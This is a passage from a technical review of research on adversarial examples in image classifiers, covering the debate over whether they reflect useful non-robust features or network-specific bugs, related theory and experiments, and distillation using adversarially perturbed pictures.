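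In this debate, an adversarial example is a "feature" if the perturbation changes a pattern in the picture that helps to classify real pictures, and a "bug" if it exploits a quirk that is specific to one trained network and has no bearing on real pictures. Nakkiran argued that both kinds exist, and that the kind an attacker finds depends on the method of attack.

Ordinary PGD follows the gradient of the loss wherever it leads. If the attacker wants a dog classified as an aeroplane, the gradient may well make the picture slightly bluer, since aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran wanted perturbations without any such clue. He trained ten more ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from different random weights, reasoning that they would share the useful patterns but not the quirks of the network under attack. For an original picture with true class $y$, his attack looks for a perturbed picture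 $x'$ that minimises

$$L(f, x', y_{\text{target}}) \;+\; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y).$$

The first term is small when the attacked network $f$ predicts the target class, and the second is small when the ten other networks $f_i$ still predict the true class. Making the dog bluer would reduce the first term but increase the second, so the attack favours changes that affect $f$ alone.

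Nakkiran tested whether the attacks transferred to a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not one of the ten, counting an attack as successful only if the network predicted the attacker's target class. He then built fixed-target training sets with both attacks and trained new networks on them. The last two columns give these networks' accuracy on ordinary test images, first against the true labels and then against labels shifted by one class.

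| Attack and limit | Success on attacked network | Attack transfer | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

As before, a high score on the shifted labels means that the new network classified images by the visible object. With Nakkiran's L∞ perturbations, the new network gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time. It gave the true label 2.5% of the time, close to the 2.7% expected if its remaining answers were spread evenly over the other nine classes. The network therefore learned nothing measurable about the true classes from the perturbations.

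Engstrom and colleagues used this result against Wallace's account. Nearly all the labels in Nakkiran's set are the attacked network's actual outputs, as with PGD. If training on such outputs were enough to copy a network, the new network should have learned to classify real pictures. A defender of Wallace could respond that the new network could learn an easier rule instead of copying the attacked one, since the visible object perfectly predicted the assigned label.

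*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* fills this gap by repeating Nakkiran's test with random targets. The visible objects don't predict these labels, so the new network can't rely on the easy rule. Accuracy still fell from 62.0% with PGD to 11.3% with the non-transferring perturbations, barely above chance. With fixed targets, it fell from 33.4% to 7.8%. Reproducing the old network therefore requires images that contain patterns other networks can use, as well as the old network's answers.

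Engstrom and colleagues replied to Nakkiran that features need not be the only cause of adversarial examples. They also made the stronger claim that networks trained on fixed-target sets learn the non-robust patterns in preference to the visible ones, as their own network had. Nakkiran's PGD results agree under the L2 limit, but under the L∞ limit his network matched the shifted labels much more often than the true ones. The preference seems to depend on the details of the attack, though the networks learn something from the perturbations in every case.

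Nakkiran pointed out that the original experiment also implies a way to sabotage training. If an attacker perturbs every training picture towards the next class but leaves the labels correct, the result is the fixed-target set with the classes renamed. A network trained on it should therefore predict the class before the correct one, calling cats birds and dogs deer, in about 43.7% of cases. He derived this from the published figures and did not test it in a separate experiment.

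### How common the bugs are

Nakkiran had to add a special term to the loss to find his bugs, so his result doesn't show how often an ordinary attack produces them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* estimates this by training four more copies of the attacked network from different random weights and comparing their average output on each picture before and after the perturbation. It divides the change by the typical difference between real pictures of the original class and the class the attack produces. A value near 1 means that the perturbation changes the other networks' output about as much as a real change of class would, and a value near 0 means that it affects only the attacked network.

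Among successful PGD attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% had values below 0.1, the cut-off for bugs, when perturbations were limited to 1/255. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at the usual limit of 8/255. Bugs evidently need smaller perturbations, but PGD moves towards shared features once the limit allows it. The cut-off is arbitrary, and the paper suggests that bugs and features lie on a continuum.

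Two further results still suggest that the distinction is real. The researchers altered both types of adversarial example with the random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes they had used in training. About 95% of the PGD examples kept their target class, while about 86% of the non-transferring ones went back to the true class, so bugs are easy to disturb.

Bugs also respond to a different remedy from shared features. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly. It cut the share of bugs at a perturbation size of 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average perturbation needed to reverse the shared features stayed at 0.38 in the L2 norm. Adversarial training raised that average to 1.61.

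In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that networks are also vulnerable because they represent more features than they have neurons, which makes the features overlap in ways an attacker can exploit. They could manipulate this overlap directly only in toy models.

### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also described a task in which the data seem to contain no fragile features, yet training produces a fragile network. The pictures are CIFAR-sized and either all black (−1 in every value) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each value. Ten percent of the pictures have the wrong label. A simple linear classifier can tell black from white even if an attacker changes every value by up to 0.9.

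Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. The network was still robust after one epoch, but by the end of training a perturbation of 0.01 was enough to change its prediction on almost every test picture. His explanation is that the network learns the sensible boundary first. To fit the wrong labels, it must then classify a few white pictures as "black" and others that differ from them only in noise as "white", so its output must change sharply over tiny distances. The effect requires both the pixel noise and the wrong labels.

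Engstrom and colleagues accepted this as a neat demonstration of vulnerability caused by overfitting. They said it also supports their view that the dataset matters, because the same network stays robust on the squares when there are no wrong labels to memorise.

Nakkiran avoided the formal definition of a non-robust feature when he described this task, because he thought it was empty. For any robust feature, one can construct a function that has the same value on every picture that could actually occur but changes sharply between those pictures. That function is useful and non-robust by the definition, so every dataset has such features. Whether they matter depends on which functions a type of network tends to learn. This criticism of the definition is fair, but it weakens the relabelling experiment less, because the experiment tests what real networks learn from real pictures.

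### Leakage of robust features

Goh measured how much of the random-target accuracy could come from the slight correlation that the attack creates between visible features and the assigned labels. He trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and used its ten class scores as features. Each score is a weighted sum of pixel values, so he could calculate exactly how far a perturbation can move it and confirm that the features are robust up to an L2 size of 0.25. He then trained a linear classifier on the relabelled sets using only these ten scores and tested it on ordinary images.

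On the random-target set it reached 23.5%. Goh presented this as at least 23.5 points of the original experiment's 88% accuracy, but the 87.9% that Ilyas and colleagues reported is for Restricted ImageNet. Their figure for random targets on CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, so robust features could account for over a third of the accuracy, although guessing alone would give 10 of the 23.5 points. The true contribution could also be larger, because ten linear features only crudely summarize what people can see, and a robust deep network would provide better ones.

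On the fixed-target set, where robust features point to the wrong class, the same method gave 6.81%, below chance. Goh found no sign of leakage in this set and concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the 44% accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues agreed about both sets and said they had created the fixed-target set partly because they were concerned about leakage.

### Two ways to make a fragile feature

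Goh also asked what a useful, non-robust feature might look like in a case simple enough to calculate. He considered linear features, which multiply each pixel value by a weight from a list $a$, add up the results and rescale the total to variance 1. For these, usefulness under attack splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\left[y f(x)\right] \;-\; \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

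The first part is the ordinary usefulness, and the second is the most that an attacker can remove from it. $\|a\|_*$ measures how far a perturbation of size 1 can move the weighted sum, and $\|a\|_\Sigma$ measures how much the sum varies across real pictures. A feature is fragile if an attacker can move it far relative to its natural variation. In the earlier example of 10,000 weak pixels, the average of the pixels has a usefulness of 0.95 and the attacker can remove 1.90, which leaves −0.95.

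Goh applied this to trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10. He split the pictures into a standard set of linear patterns, ordered by how much the pictures vary along each one. The fragile patterns, which are mostly fine detail, were also less useful, so no single pattern was both clearly useful and clearly fragile. He could build a feature that was both by adding many of the fragile patterns together, each with the sign that matched its slight correlation with the label. The weak pixels work in the same way, and Goh thought this construction was closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

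His other construction mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Suppose $g$ has a usefulness of 0.9 and barely moves under attack, while $h$ is unrelated to $g$ or the label but an attacker can shift it by 5. The mixture $0.8g + 0.6h$ still has variance 1. Its usefulness is 0.72, all of it from $g$, and the attacker can subtract at least 3 by moving $h$. The mixture therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature.

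Engstrom and colleagues explained in their reply how the fixed-target experiment can distinguish these two constructions. Attacking the mixture would reverse only $h$, leaving $g$ paired with the wrong label, and a network trained on the result would fail on real pictures. Attacking the sum of weak patterns reverses the useful part itself, so a new network can learn from it. The networks in the experiment did learn, so mixtures cannot be the whole explanation. Goh noted that nobody had a short definition separating the two cases, and Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the theory still needed one.

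### What this means for training students

The claim that ordinary networks use fragile patterns with real predictive value still holds after the exchange. It rests mainly on the fixed-target set, which two sceptics reproduced and in which Goh found no leakage. The exchange did not support the broader claim suggested by the paper's title, that adversarial examples are features and not bugs. Wallace was right that the new network learns from the old one, but the old network could still have found those patterns in real photographs. The exchange did not settle how far the patterns are a property of the data and how far they depend on the type of network that learns them.

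On Wallace's reading, a teacher can pass part of what it has learned to a small network through altered pictures alone, without soft labels and even if the student has a different architecture. The choice of pictures is therefore part of the training method. Pictures perturbed along patterns that many networks share can help a student with real photographs, while those perturbed to exploit one teacher's quirks are unlikely to. But if the teacher is an ordinary one, much of what the student gains from the shared patterns may be as easy to reverse in the student as it was in the teacher.

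## Later tests of what can be learned from perturbations

All the image networks in the 2019 dispute learned by predicting labels, so the fragile patterns they shared could be a property of the images or a by-product of that training method. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to distinguish between these explanations by giving the same altered images to networks with other training tasks.

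### Tasks without labels

Three of the tasks Li and colleagues used need no labels. In contrastive learning, the network learns to give similar activations to two differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same picture, and dissimilar activations to different pictures. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden patches. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from a picture. None of these produces a classifier, so Li and colleagues froze each trained network and used the labels to fit a linear classifier to its activations. A fourth network learned from labels in the usual way.

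The altered pictures came from the activation-matching procedure of Ilyas and colleagues, which used a robust network for the robust set and an ordinary one for the non-robust set. For each task, Li and colleagues divided the test accuracy after training on the altered set by the test accuracy after training on the original pictures. A set's overall score is its lowest ratio across the four tasks.

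On CIFAR-10, the robust set scored 0.791 and the non-robust set 0.307. A score of 0.307 means an accuracy of at most 30.7% on at least one task, where guessing would give 10%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134. The two Tiny-ImageNet sets differed more on the diffusion task than with labels. The non-robust set kept 0.645 of the original accuracy with labels but only 0.141 with the diffusion task, while the robust set kept 0.880 and 0.861.

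Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. They compared these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that a network has learned to associate with a class.

The experiment's design probably explains part of this result. In the non-robust set, the pattern that predicts the label is faint, and the visible object is unrelated to the label. A network trained to fill in patches benefits greatly from representing the visible object and almost not at all from keeping the faint pattern, so it may discard the pattern before the linear classifier is trained on the labels. A low score would then show that filling in patches did not require the pattern. The pattern could still predict the class, which is all that the definition by Ilyas and colleagues requires.

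A second experiment partly addresses this objection. Li and colleagues started from random noise and used networks trained on each of the label-free tasks to make non-robust images. They then trained new networks on these images with all four tasks. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images.

| Task of the network that supplied the features | New network: labels | Contrastive | Masked patches | Diffusion |
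|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
| Masked patches | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
| Diffusion | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |

The top row is the most informative. A network that learns from labels would be expected to pick up a pattern that predicts them, yet it reached only 18.71%, while a contrastive network reached 60.02% from the same pictures. When the procedure started from real pictures instead of noise, the label-trained network reached 22.18% and the contrastive network 41.80%. The middle row is much less informative because the features from masked patches were hardly more useful for their own task than for contrastive learning.

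Adversarial examples followed the same division, transferring well between three label-trained networks of different architectures but poorly between networks with different training tasks, even when both were ResNet-50s. The division isn't absolute, though. When Li and colleagues tested whether attacking the contrastive loss also damages classification, attacking the full loss lowered accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%. When the attack left out the random crops and extra layers that contrastive training adds, accuracy fell to 59.76%. A simpler attack that only pushes the activations away from those of the clean picture lowered it to 33.20%.

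So the training task matters a good deal, apparently more than the architecture. But the comparison with a backdoor seems too strong, because a backdoor mark has no relation to its class in real photographs, while networks that learn non-robust features from altered pictures can also classify real photographs.

### Small parts of meaningful patterns

An earlier hypothesis may explain how a pattern can look like noise and still relate to the object. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) distinguished two kinds of non-robust feature. One responds to artefacts, which are regularities in a dataset unrelated to anything a person would recognise. The other responds to a small piece of a recognisable pattern, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Such a piece can be highly predictive, but a small change is enough to add or remove it. Springer and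 colleagues called features of this second kind "entangled" with robust ones and proposed that ordinary networks learn many of them.

Springer and colleagues combined the two datasets of Ilyas and colleagues by training networks on relabelled adversarial examples and testing them on pictures rebuilt from a robust network's activations. Only robust features should predict the label in the rebuilt pictures. If non-robust features were separate artefacts, these pictures would not contain them and the networks would do no better than guessing. The results below are ranges because Springer and colleagues used several robust networks, trained with L2 perturbation limits from 1/16 to 1. ImageNet-9 is a version of ImageNet with nine merged classes.

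| Training targets | CIFAR-10, ordinary test | CIFAR-10, rebuilt tests | ImageNet-9, ordinary test | ImageNet-9, rebuilt tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8% | 21.4–23.4% | 49.2% | 24.3–31.4% |
| Fixed | 21.9% | 11.1–14.3% | 38.3% | 21.8–24.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The fixed-target row is the stricter test because any accuracy above chance must come from non-robust features that remained in the rebuilt pictures. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is only one to four points above chance. The margin is larger on ImageNet-9, although the 11.1% chance level assumes nine equally common classes. Entangled features therefore seem to exist, but they account for a modest part of what these networks learned, at least on CIFAR-10.

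This hypothesis is compatible with the results of Li and colleagues. The fine texture of whiskers does indicate a cat, so training a network to identify cats will make it very sensitive to that texture, whereas training it to fill in missing patches encourages this sensitivity much less.

### Why a perturbation contains the training pictures

The experiments so far show that networks can learn from perturbations without showing how a perturbation comes to contain anything about a class. For very simple networks, there is now a proof. It considers two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a network with one hidden layer:

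$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi(\langle v_i, x\rangle + a_i).$$

Each hidden neuron multiplies the picture $x$ by its weights $v_i$ and adds a constant $a_i$. The function $\phi$ leaves positive results unchanged and shrinks negative ones or sets them to zero. The network then multiplies each neuron's output by a fixed weight $\alpha_i$ and adds the results.

The main idea takes three steps:

1. When the network trains on a picture $x_k$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $v_i$ is a multiple of $x_k$. Each update therefore adds or subtracts a little of the training pictures themselves.
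2. After training, every $v_i$ is its random starting value plus a weighted sum of training pictures.
3. The gradient of the output with respect to the pixels is a weighted sum of the $v_i$, so it too contains a weighted sum of training pictures. A gradient attack moves the picture along this direction.

If the classes are cats and dogs, a perturbation towards "cat" is roughly a faint blend of the training images of cats minus a faint blend of those of dogs. Wallace and his critics disagreed about whether perturbations contain information about the data or about the network. In this simple case, perturbations contain both, because the network's weights are largely built from the data.

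The first version of the proof, in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), needs strong assumptions. The training images must be nearly orthogonal, meaning that multiplying any two value by value and adding up the results gives a number close to zero. Training must continue indefinitely, and the permitted perturbation must shrink as the number of images grows. The orthogonality condition can hold only if there are no more training images than values per image. CIFAR-10 cannot meet this condition because it has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each.

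Under these assumptions, the decision boundary of a network trained on relabelled adversarial examples comes from two terms. The first is the effect of the mislabelled pictures, and the second is the original network's boundary scaled by the size of the perturbation. If the new labels are random, the effects of the mislabelled pictures largely cancel out. For a test picture that is weakly related to all $N$ training pictures, the first term grows no faster than $d/N$, where $d$ is the number of values per picture, while the second grows as $d/\sqrt{N}$. With enough training pictures, the second term is larger, and the new network gives the same answers as the original except on inputs that closely resemble a few particular training pictures.

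In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki dropped the condition on the data. They assumed instead that the hidden layer is very wide. In a wide enough layer each neuron's weights barely move during training, so almost no neuron switches between its positive and negative range, and the weighted sum becomes possible to calculate. For the simplest loss function, the perturbation $r_n$ of picture $x_n$ points along

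$$\frac{T}{N}\sum_{k} y_k\,\Phi(x_n,x_k)\,x_k+\xi_n ,$$

where $T$ is the training time and $y_k$ is the label of picture $x_k$. The weight $\Phi$ is always positive and is larger for training pictures that resemble $x_n$. The remainder $\xi_n$ stays small while the sum can grow with training time and with the number of pixels.

Their main theorem gives three conditions under which a second network, trained only on perturbations or on the mislabelled adversarial examples, very probably gives an input the same class as the original network. The input must be far enough from an approximation of the first network's boundary and from an approximation of the second's, and the two approximations must agree about its class. The last condition is close to the conclusion itself, so the theorem's value depends largely on how often that condition holds. It holds when an input is consistently more similar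 to the training pictures of one class than to those of the other.

The theorem leaves out most of what makes real image classifiers work. A deep network responds to shapes and textures wherever they appear in a picture, but the patterns in the proof are whole training pictures added together pixel by pixel. The proof also covers only two classes and an attack with a single gradient step. It does not separate robust from non-robust features, a question Kumano and colleagues said in their first paper that they did not consider. A blend of cat pictures minus a blend of dog pictures might well be a fairly robust pattern. The proof therefore supports the claim that perturbations contain information about classes, but not the claim that this information is fragile. Li and Li (2024) address fragility directly in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, proving that for data with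 a simple built-in structure, ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust feature while adversarial training strengthens the robust one.

The first of the two papers by Kumano and colleagues also includes experiments on cases its theory does not cover. With a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, L2 perturbations gave a new network 77.1% accuracy with random targets and 42.8% with fixed ones. Perturbations of only a few pixels still gave 54.9% and 16.8%. The researchers also added perturbations to pure random noise, which in the theory is the easier case because there are no visible objects to mislead the new network. This worked to some extent for handwritten digits (27.9% to 33.2%, depending on the norm) and pictures of clothing (26.2% to 30.2%), but accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about chance level (9.7% to 10.2%). Kumano and colleagues suggested that noise may be too different from photographs for what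 a network learns from it to carry over.

### Sorting adversarial examples one by one

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* separates shared features from Nakkiran's bugs by the effect of a perturbation on four retrained copies of the attacked network. With $\tilde f$ for the copies' average output, the measure is

$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{\text{src}})\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho}.$$

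$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how different two sets of probabilities are. $x_{\text{src}}$ and $x_{\text{adv}}$ are the picture before and after the attack, and $\rho$ is the average distance for real pictures of the two classes. Suppose real cats and dogs differ by 0.8 on average, and an attack that makes the attacked network classify a cat as a dog changes the copies' output by only 0.04. The value is then 0.05, which is below the cut-off of 0.1, so the example counts as a bug.

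All the copies have the same architecture and learn the same task from the same pictures. If this training gives every copy the same quirk, the measure will count the quirk as a feature of the data, because it only separates what one network has learned from what similar networks share. The results of Li and colleagues make this limitation more serious.

The test is still informative when applied to robust networks. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, bugs made up 36.6% of successful attacks at a perturbation limit of 8/255, compared with 0.2% for an ordinary network. The share is higher because the attacker can't alter the robust network's shared features with so small a perturbation, so far fewer attacks succeed. It doesn't mean that adversarial training creates bugs. At a limit of 32/255, the attacker can alter the shared features, and the share of bugs falls to 3.5%.

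Robust training sets pass on much less robustness than one might hope. Li and colleagues trained networks with labels on such a set and measured a robust accuracy of 12.37% under AutoAttack at 4/255. With a set built from a different robust network, robust accuracy was 3.52% with labels and 0.23% with contrastive learning. They concluded that robust features in the data aren't enough to make a network robust and that networks have some further weakness. Leaving out random crops and flips during training reduced robust accuracy under an L2 attack from 19.49% to 8.24%.

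*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* found the same gap and tested whether bugs could explain it. Its network trained on robust pictures had robust accuracy of 42.2% at 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 83.2% and 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. But bugs made up only 9.6% of the successful attacks at 8/255. The other attacks changed features that retrained copies of the network shared, so the network had apparently learned non-robust features from pictures meant to contain only robust ones.

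The researchers checked this by building a second robust set from the activations of the network trained on the first. Its pictures looked like the random ones they started from, as they do when the activations come from an ordinary network. This is a judgement by eye, but it agrees with the measurements. The researchers prefer to explain the result by entanglement. If a robust feature is made up of many small fragile ones, a picture that contains the robust feature also contains the fragile ones, and ordinary training can use those. A set of pictures therefore cannot by itself force a network to use robust features.

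### How much of image space counts as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, gave a very different account, which starts from how a network classifies images that nobody would ever photograph. They defined the network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible inputs for which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample the manifold for "cat", they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network confidently classified the image as a cat.

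They then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupy. One of their measures is the participation ratio,

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th of their main directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and equals the total number of dimensions if the samples vary equally in all of them. For real CIFAR-10 pictures of a single class it is about 10. For the inputs that an ordinary WideResNet confidently assigned to one class, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072.

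Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network accepts exponentially more inputs as cats than a person would, and most of them look like noise. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch "exponential misalignment" and propose it as the basic cause of adversarial examples, because if the region for "cat" extends in almost every direction, any picture of a dog must lie close to it.

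If the account is right, more robust networks should have regions of lower dimension, and this held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The most robust had a participation ratio of about 250, still far above that of real pictures. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the classes with the lowest ratios (80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses) produced some samples that people can recognise. The researchers also predicted, and found, that starting points lie further from regions of lower dimension.

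These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Robust networks are generally less confident, and typically classify test pictures correctly with only 60% to 70% confidence. A threshold of 0.9 is therefore stricter for them, which alone may shrink their regions. The two predictions also overlap. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, the samples remain almost as varied as the starting noise, which produces both a short distance and a high dimension.

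The two accounts disagree most clearly about what a perturbation contains. On the feature account, it adds something that helps to identify the target class in real photographs. On the geometric account, it only has to move the image into a nearby region, and that move need not have anything to do with real cats. The relabelling experiments count against the geometric account as a complete explanation, because it does not explain why a second network would learn to recognise real cats from such perturbations. The geometric account explains the noise pictures better. If they were full of useful cat patterns, one might expect networks to learn from similar pictures, but in the CIFAR-10 experiments by Kumano and colleagues, networks learned nothing from perturbed noise.

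The accounts also suggest different remedies. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* treats bugs and fragile features as separate weaknesses that respond to different kinds of training, whereas Salvatore and colleagues argue that classifiers can't be robust until the regions shrink. Both could be partly right. The regions may be so large because classifiers rely on many faint patterns, and many noise images will contain enough of those patterns by chance. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

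### Altered pictures with correct labels

If networks learn from faint patterns, someone who can alter the training pictures can influence what they learn without changing the labels. Nakkiran had inferred this from the relabelling experiment. Work in 2021 on "delusive adversaries" confirmed that imperceptible changes to correctly labelled training pictures can make a network perform badly on ordinary ones. The network learns the added patterns because they predict the training labels, then makes mistakes when they are missing or indicate a different class. The same work proposed adversarial training as a remedy. Each original picture lies within a small distance of its altered version, so a network that learns to classify everything within that distance of the altered version correctly also learns to classify the original. This works only if the training limit is at least as large as the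 hidden changes, and it reduces clean accuracy, as adversarial training usually does. The protection is also incomplete, since later work cited by Kumano and colleagues used non-robust features to make adversarially trained networks less robust.

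## Attacking the teacher to make a small student more accurate

If ordinary networks get part of their accuracy from faint patterns, a small student might become more accurate by copying its teacher's response to those patterns. Plain distillation uses unaltered training pictures, in which the faint patterns and the visible object usually indicate the same class, so the student can match the teacher without learning how much weight the teacher gives to each. Three groups of researchers therefore perturbed pictures to attack the teacher and trained the student on the teacher's responses to these pictures as well as the unaltered ones, mainly to improve the student's accuracy rather than its resistance to attack.

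A gain from such training could come from the non-robust features that the attack changes. It could also come simply from having more of the teacher's answers to learn from, since Wallace's experiments suggest that a network's answers can pass on knowledge even when the pictures have nothing to do with the task. Comparisons with random noise and with data augmentation (routine changes, such as crops and flips, that make a training set more varied) help to tell these explanations apart.

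### Pictures on the teacher's decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs for which its two highest scores are equal. Heo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Distillation with Adversarial Samples Supporting Decision Boundary*, argued that an accurate teacher probably has a better boundary than its student, and that pictures close to this boundary would teach the student most about it. They made such pictures by attacking the teacher and called them boundary-supporting samples. In each training batch of 256 pictures, the method works like this:

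1. Choose up to 64 pictures that the teacher and the student both classify correctly, preferring those on which their probabilities differ most.
2. For each picture, draw a target class at random, giving each wrong class a chance proportional to the teacher's probability for it.
3. Change the picture in small steps until the teacher's answer switches to the target class.
4. Train the student to match the teacher's soft labels on the changed picture, alongside the usual distillation.

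Step 2 favours the classes that the teacher comes closest to confusing with the correct one. For the cat picture, with logits of 5 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "lorry", it picks "dog" 88% of the time and "lorry" 12%.

In step 3, the attack lowers the difference between two of the teacher's logits, $L(x)=z_{\text{true}}(x)-z_{\text{target}}(x)$. This is positive while the teacher prefers the true class and zero on the boundary. Each update is

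$$x_{i+1}=x_i-\eta\,\big(L(x_i)+c\big)\,\frac{\nabla L(x_i)}{\|\nabla L(x_i)\|_2}.$$

The fraction at the end gives the step's direction and has length 1, so the factor in front of it sets the step's length. Heo and colleagues used η = 0.3. For the cat picture and the target "dog", $L$ starts at 3 and the first step is slightly longer than 0.9. When $L$ has fallen to 0.1, the step is slightly longer than 0.03. The steps therefore get shorter as the picture nears the boundary, and the small constant $c$ keeps them from shrinking towards zero before the picture crosses it.

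The attack succeeds and stops when $L$ becomes negative, which leaves the picture just beyond the boundary. If a third class overtakes both of the others, or if ten steps are not enough, the method discards the picture. Unlike PGD, the attack has no size limit ε, so the size of the perturbation depends mainly on how far away the boundary is.

For a picture $x$ with label $y$ and its changed version $x_b$, the student's loss is

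$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p_S(x),y\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p_S^{(t)}(x),p_T^{(t)}(x)\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p_S^{(t)}(x_b),p_T^{(t)}(x_b)\big),$$

with a temperature $t$ of 3. The first two terms are plain distillation, and the third is the addition. At the boundary, the teacher's two leading logits are almost equal. If they are both 3.5 and the logit for "lorry" is still 0, the soft labels are 0.43 for "cat", 0.43 for "dog" and 0.13 for "lorry". The student learns where the teacher's preference changes, not just which class it prefers. Heo and colleagues reduced β from 2 to 0 over the first three-quarters of training, because the student became less accurate if the third term was still active at the end.

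The results below are averages over ten training runs.

| Dataset | Teacher | Student | Labels only | Plain distillation | With boundary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-26, 92.55% | ResNet-8 | 86.02% | 86.66% | 87.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-26, 92.55% | ResNet-14 | 89.11% | 89.75% | 90.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-26, 92.55% | ResNet-20 | 90.16% | 90.77% | 91.23% |
| ImageNet at 32 by 32 pixels | ResNet-32, 48.04% | ResNet-8 | 31.94% | 32.43% | 32.69% |
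| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-42, 56.10% | ResNet-10 | 50.68% | 52.35% | 52.99% |

Heo and colleagues' published code distills a ResNet-26 into a ResNet-10 on CIFAR-10, but their paper uses a ResNet-10 only on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, adding boundary pictures to plain distillation raised accuracy by 0.46 to 0.66 points, while plain distillation alone had raised it by only 0.61 to 0.64 points over training on labels. These gains are small, but averaging ten runs makes them more credible than they would be from single runs. On Tiny-ImageNet, two methods that also match internal activations did better than plain distillation with boundary pictures, reaching 53.52% (FitNets) and 53.43% (FSP), although adding boundary pictures to FSP raised it to 53.86%.

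The advantage grew when Heo and colleagues gave the student less data, down to a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set. They took this as evidence of better generalisation. However, the teacher had trained on the full set, so the boundary pictures may partly have given the student information about the training images it was missing.

### Noise as a substitute for the attack

Heo and colleagues explained their results in terms of boundaries and did not mention non-robust features. The two ideas are compatible, since the direction that takes a picture to the boundary fastest probably includes patterns the teacher relies on. The researchers also measured whether the student's boundary became more like the teacher's. For each test picture, they found the perturbation that took it to the teacher's boundary and the one that took it to the student's, then compared their lengths and directions. A score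 of 1 means the two perturbations are the same.

Plain distillation raised the length score of a ResNet-8 from 0.52 to 0.69 but left its direction score at about 0.18. Boundary pictures raised the direction score to 0.20, and raised that of a ResNet-14 from 0.22 to 0.25. Both students became slightly more sensitive to the same changes as their teacher, which would be expected if they had learned some of the same fragile patterns. But the scores are still low, and training on perturbations in the teacher's directions might raise them even if the perturbations contained none of these patterns.

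A more informative experiment replaced the boundary pictures with other altered versions of the training pictures. The teacher was the ResNet-26 and the student was a ResNet-8.

| Altered pictures | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (plain distillation) | 86.66% |
| Random noise | 86.73% |
| Perturbations that minimise $L$ under the L2 norm | 86.94% |
| DeepFool, which looks for the nearest boundary | 86.95% |
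| FGSM | 87.06% |
| Boundary-supporting samples | 87.32% |

Adding random noise to the pictures raised the student's accuracy by only 0.07 points, so the benefit does not come from using the teacher's outputs on arbitrarily altered pictures. When Heo and colleagues chose the target class uniformly at random, accuracy with boundary pictures was 87.08%, about the same as with FGSM. Much of the method's lead over FGSM therefore seems to come from targeting the classes that the teacher nearly confuses.

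The noise comparison still cannot show that non-robust features are responsible. A little random noise usually changes a classifier's answer very little, so the student learns almost nothing new from it. Near the boundary, the teacher's answer changes quickly and is informative even if the perturbation exploits a quirk of that one network. Nakkiran's attack could help test whether non-robust features matter, because it changes one network's answer without changing those of other trained networks. If boundary pictures made with this attack helped the student just as much, the student would not need patterns that other networks can use. Heo and colleagues did not run such a test.

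### Copying the teacher's response to fragile patterns

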